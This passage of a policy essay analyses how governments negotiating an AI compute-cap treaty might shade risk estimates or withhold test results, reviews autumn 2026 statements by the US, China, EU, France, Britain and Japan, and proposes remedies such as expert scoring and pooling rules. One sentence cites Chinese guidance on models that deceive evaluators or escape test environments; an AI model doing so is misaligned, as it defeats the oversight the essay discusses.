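The last row is just past the point where only one message is left, so the message conveys nothing. According to *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), the number of messages falls to N when b reaches 1/(2N(N + 1)), so it falls to two at 1/12 and to one at 1/4. On this scale, those values of b correspond to caps 3.2 and 32 times the treaty's. Two governments with tolerances as close as 1% and 10% are therefore too far apart for one to learn anything from the other's unsupported word.

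The ranges are narrowest at the low end, where the informed state is speaking against its own interest. A government that wants a high cap is credible when it warns that danger begins below 10^25, but its claim that danger begins much higher carries little information. A vague finding might also reflect divergent interests rather than ignorance, in which case more research would not narrow it.

In the model, the sender speaks once, faces no penalty for lying, and cannot be checked. Real negotiations last for years, several states have competent scientists, and a government caught lying suffers for it later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models like Crawford and Sobel's with those in which others can verify any claim, so a party may withhold information but not lie. Evidence about AI systems falls somewhere between these two cases.

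### Evidence that only some states hold

A few companies hold the best evidence on how much compute it takes to reach dangerous capabilities, because they know how much they used and what their unreleased models did in tests. Their governments can obtain this evidence and decide who else gets it. CNA reports that on 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. The institute is one of the few public bodies able to run such tests independently, and it went without early access while the block lasted.

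Withholding test results can bias the estimate even if every published result is true. Suppose a company finds the specified capability in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. If a panel learned of this, the 1% point would fall 15-fold, to 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Proof that every model up to Grok 4 was harmless would raise it by a far larger factor. A state that wants a high cap therefore gains by publishing reassuring results and withholding alarming ones, and a state that wants a low cap gains by doing the opposite.

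If other governments know that a state runs a standard cyberattack test on each new model, and it publishes nine results but withholds the tenth, they can infer roughly what the tenth showed. They can't do this if they don't know which tests exist. A register listing the date and model for each test, but not the results, would therefore be useful even if states refused to share anything more. About 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called in October for an international body that would keep a registry of serious security incidents and eventually make it public, but that registry would cover accidents, not ordinary test results.

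Sharing has hardly begun. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. A government can shade that threshold too, by defining "serious" narrowly enough to keep an incident to itself. In China, regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants in American companies are also only a proposal.

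### What governments said in autumn 2026

The American position is mixed. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) On 20 November he announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump also told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

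US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the American and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Four days before he said so, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

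Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two governments' texts on their September agreement, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical and describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The understanding that humans must take part in military decisions is less firm, because Bessent described it on television but no written statement from the talks contains it. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is non-binding Chinese guidance, mentions models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, and recommends that developers check safety during training.

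The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with risks from rogue AI systems. She was speaking about existing law, not a treaty.

Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies on 9 November around independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers, according to his post, which NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) prints in full. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not among the six governments that first joined its declaration. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Japan's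 prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked for closer exchanges on assessing risk and added that states might monitor models in different ways.

None of these statements contains an amount of compute or a probability, so they don't reveal what cap any of the six would want. Testing is the most common subject.

### Remedies

Negotiators could settle the tolerated risk openly and separately from the estimate. In the example, a median vote on risk alone would choose 5%, and the cap would be 3.4 × 10^24, the same as under the shaded reports. But the treaty would record a risk of 5% and a median of 10^27, which all five states believe, instead of a risk of 1% and a median of 10^28, which none of them believes. States could then correct the estimate as new evidence appeared, and citizens would know what risk their governments had accepted.

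The five states shade their estimates because the treaty fixed the acceptable risk at 1% before they reported. If a panel publishes its estimate first and states choose the acceptable risk afterwards, a state that wants a higher cap can ask for a higher acceptable risk instead. It may still prefer to shade, because a minister would find a 1% risk easier to defend at home than a 10% one.

Another remedy is to have the estimate made by experts who serve in a personal capacity, like the members of the UN panel, instead of by delegations. Governments could not formally instruct these experts, but they could still choose them. Suppose that a country has ten qualified experts whose honest medians are spread around 10^27 with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If its government nominates the one with the highest figure, that expert's median will on average be about 10^28.5, which is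 nearly the figure that state D wanted, even though the expert is sincere. The selection procedure therefore deserves more attention than the oath of independence. A random draw from a list of qualified candidates would be hard to rig, though few governments would like it.

In the disputes over the burning embers and ractopamine, governments fought over texts and limits that experts had already drafted, so those cases don't settle whether nominated experts themselves report figures they don't believe. Such shading would be difficult to detect in this field. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, so even honest experts' estimates may differ widely.

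Publishing each expert's judgement would let readers see whether members nominated by governments that want high caps consistently gave higher figures than independent researchers with the same evidence. The UN panel has at most two members from any one country, so the pattern would have to be strong to be noticeable. Naming the experts would make them more accountable but would also let a government see whether its nominee had been helpful, so it would be safer to publish the figures under code numbers, together with each expert's reasons.

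How the panel combines the judgements matters as much as whether it publishes them. Suppose 39 of 40 experts hold the illustrative distribution and one claims a median of 10^20 with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the panel pools all 40 distributions with equal weight, the 1% point falls from 3.2 × 10^23 to about 6 × 10^19, because the lone expert has 2.5% of the weight and a cautious cap depends on the lowest 1% of the pooled distribution. An expert who shaded upwards could barely move the 1% point. If the panel instead takes the median of the 40 individual 1% points, the lone expert has no effect, but four sincere experts with evidence that danger begins early would have no effect either. The median is the better basis for a treaty number, provided the panel prints the dissenters' figures and arguments next to it and has to answer them.

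The last remedy is to score experts on related questions whose answers will soon be known. Danger-onset compute may never be observed directly, but within a year everyone will know whether a particular model has passed a particular test. A simple score penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say so and 0.25 if they say 10%. An honest answer always has the lowest expected penalty under this rule, but shading raises that penalty only by the square of the distortion, so small distortions add very little.

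Scoring forecasts against outcomes exposes false precision well. If an expert's honest standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude but the expert reports 0.83, the reported likely ranges will contain the true value about 40% of the time instead of 66%, or on about eight of 20 questions instead of 13. Understated tail probabilities take more questions to detect. If an expert gives 30 independent events a 1% chance each, but the real chance is 10%, two or more will happen about 82% of the time, compared with about 4% if the expert were right.

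An expert could still forecast test results honestly, build an excellent record, and shade only the estimate that sets the cap. The proxies therefore need to be close to the real question. The closest would be tests on smaller versions of the same model, with the compute disclosed, and experts could give their ranges before anyone ran them. Some governments have already promised part of what this would take. The Paris declaration's signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), and the governments among them plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the signatories decide what counts as sensitive, and they would be most likely to withhold results like one showing that a fairly small model can break into well-defended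 networks.
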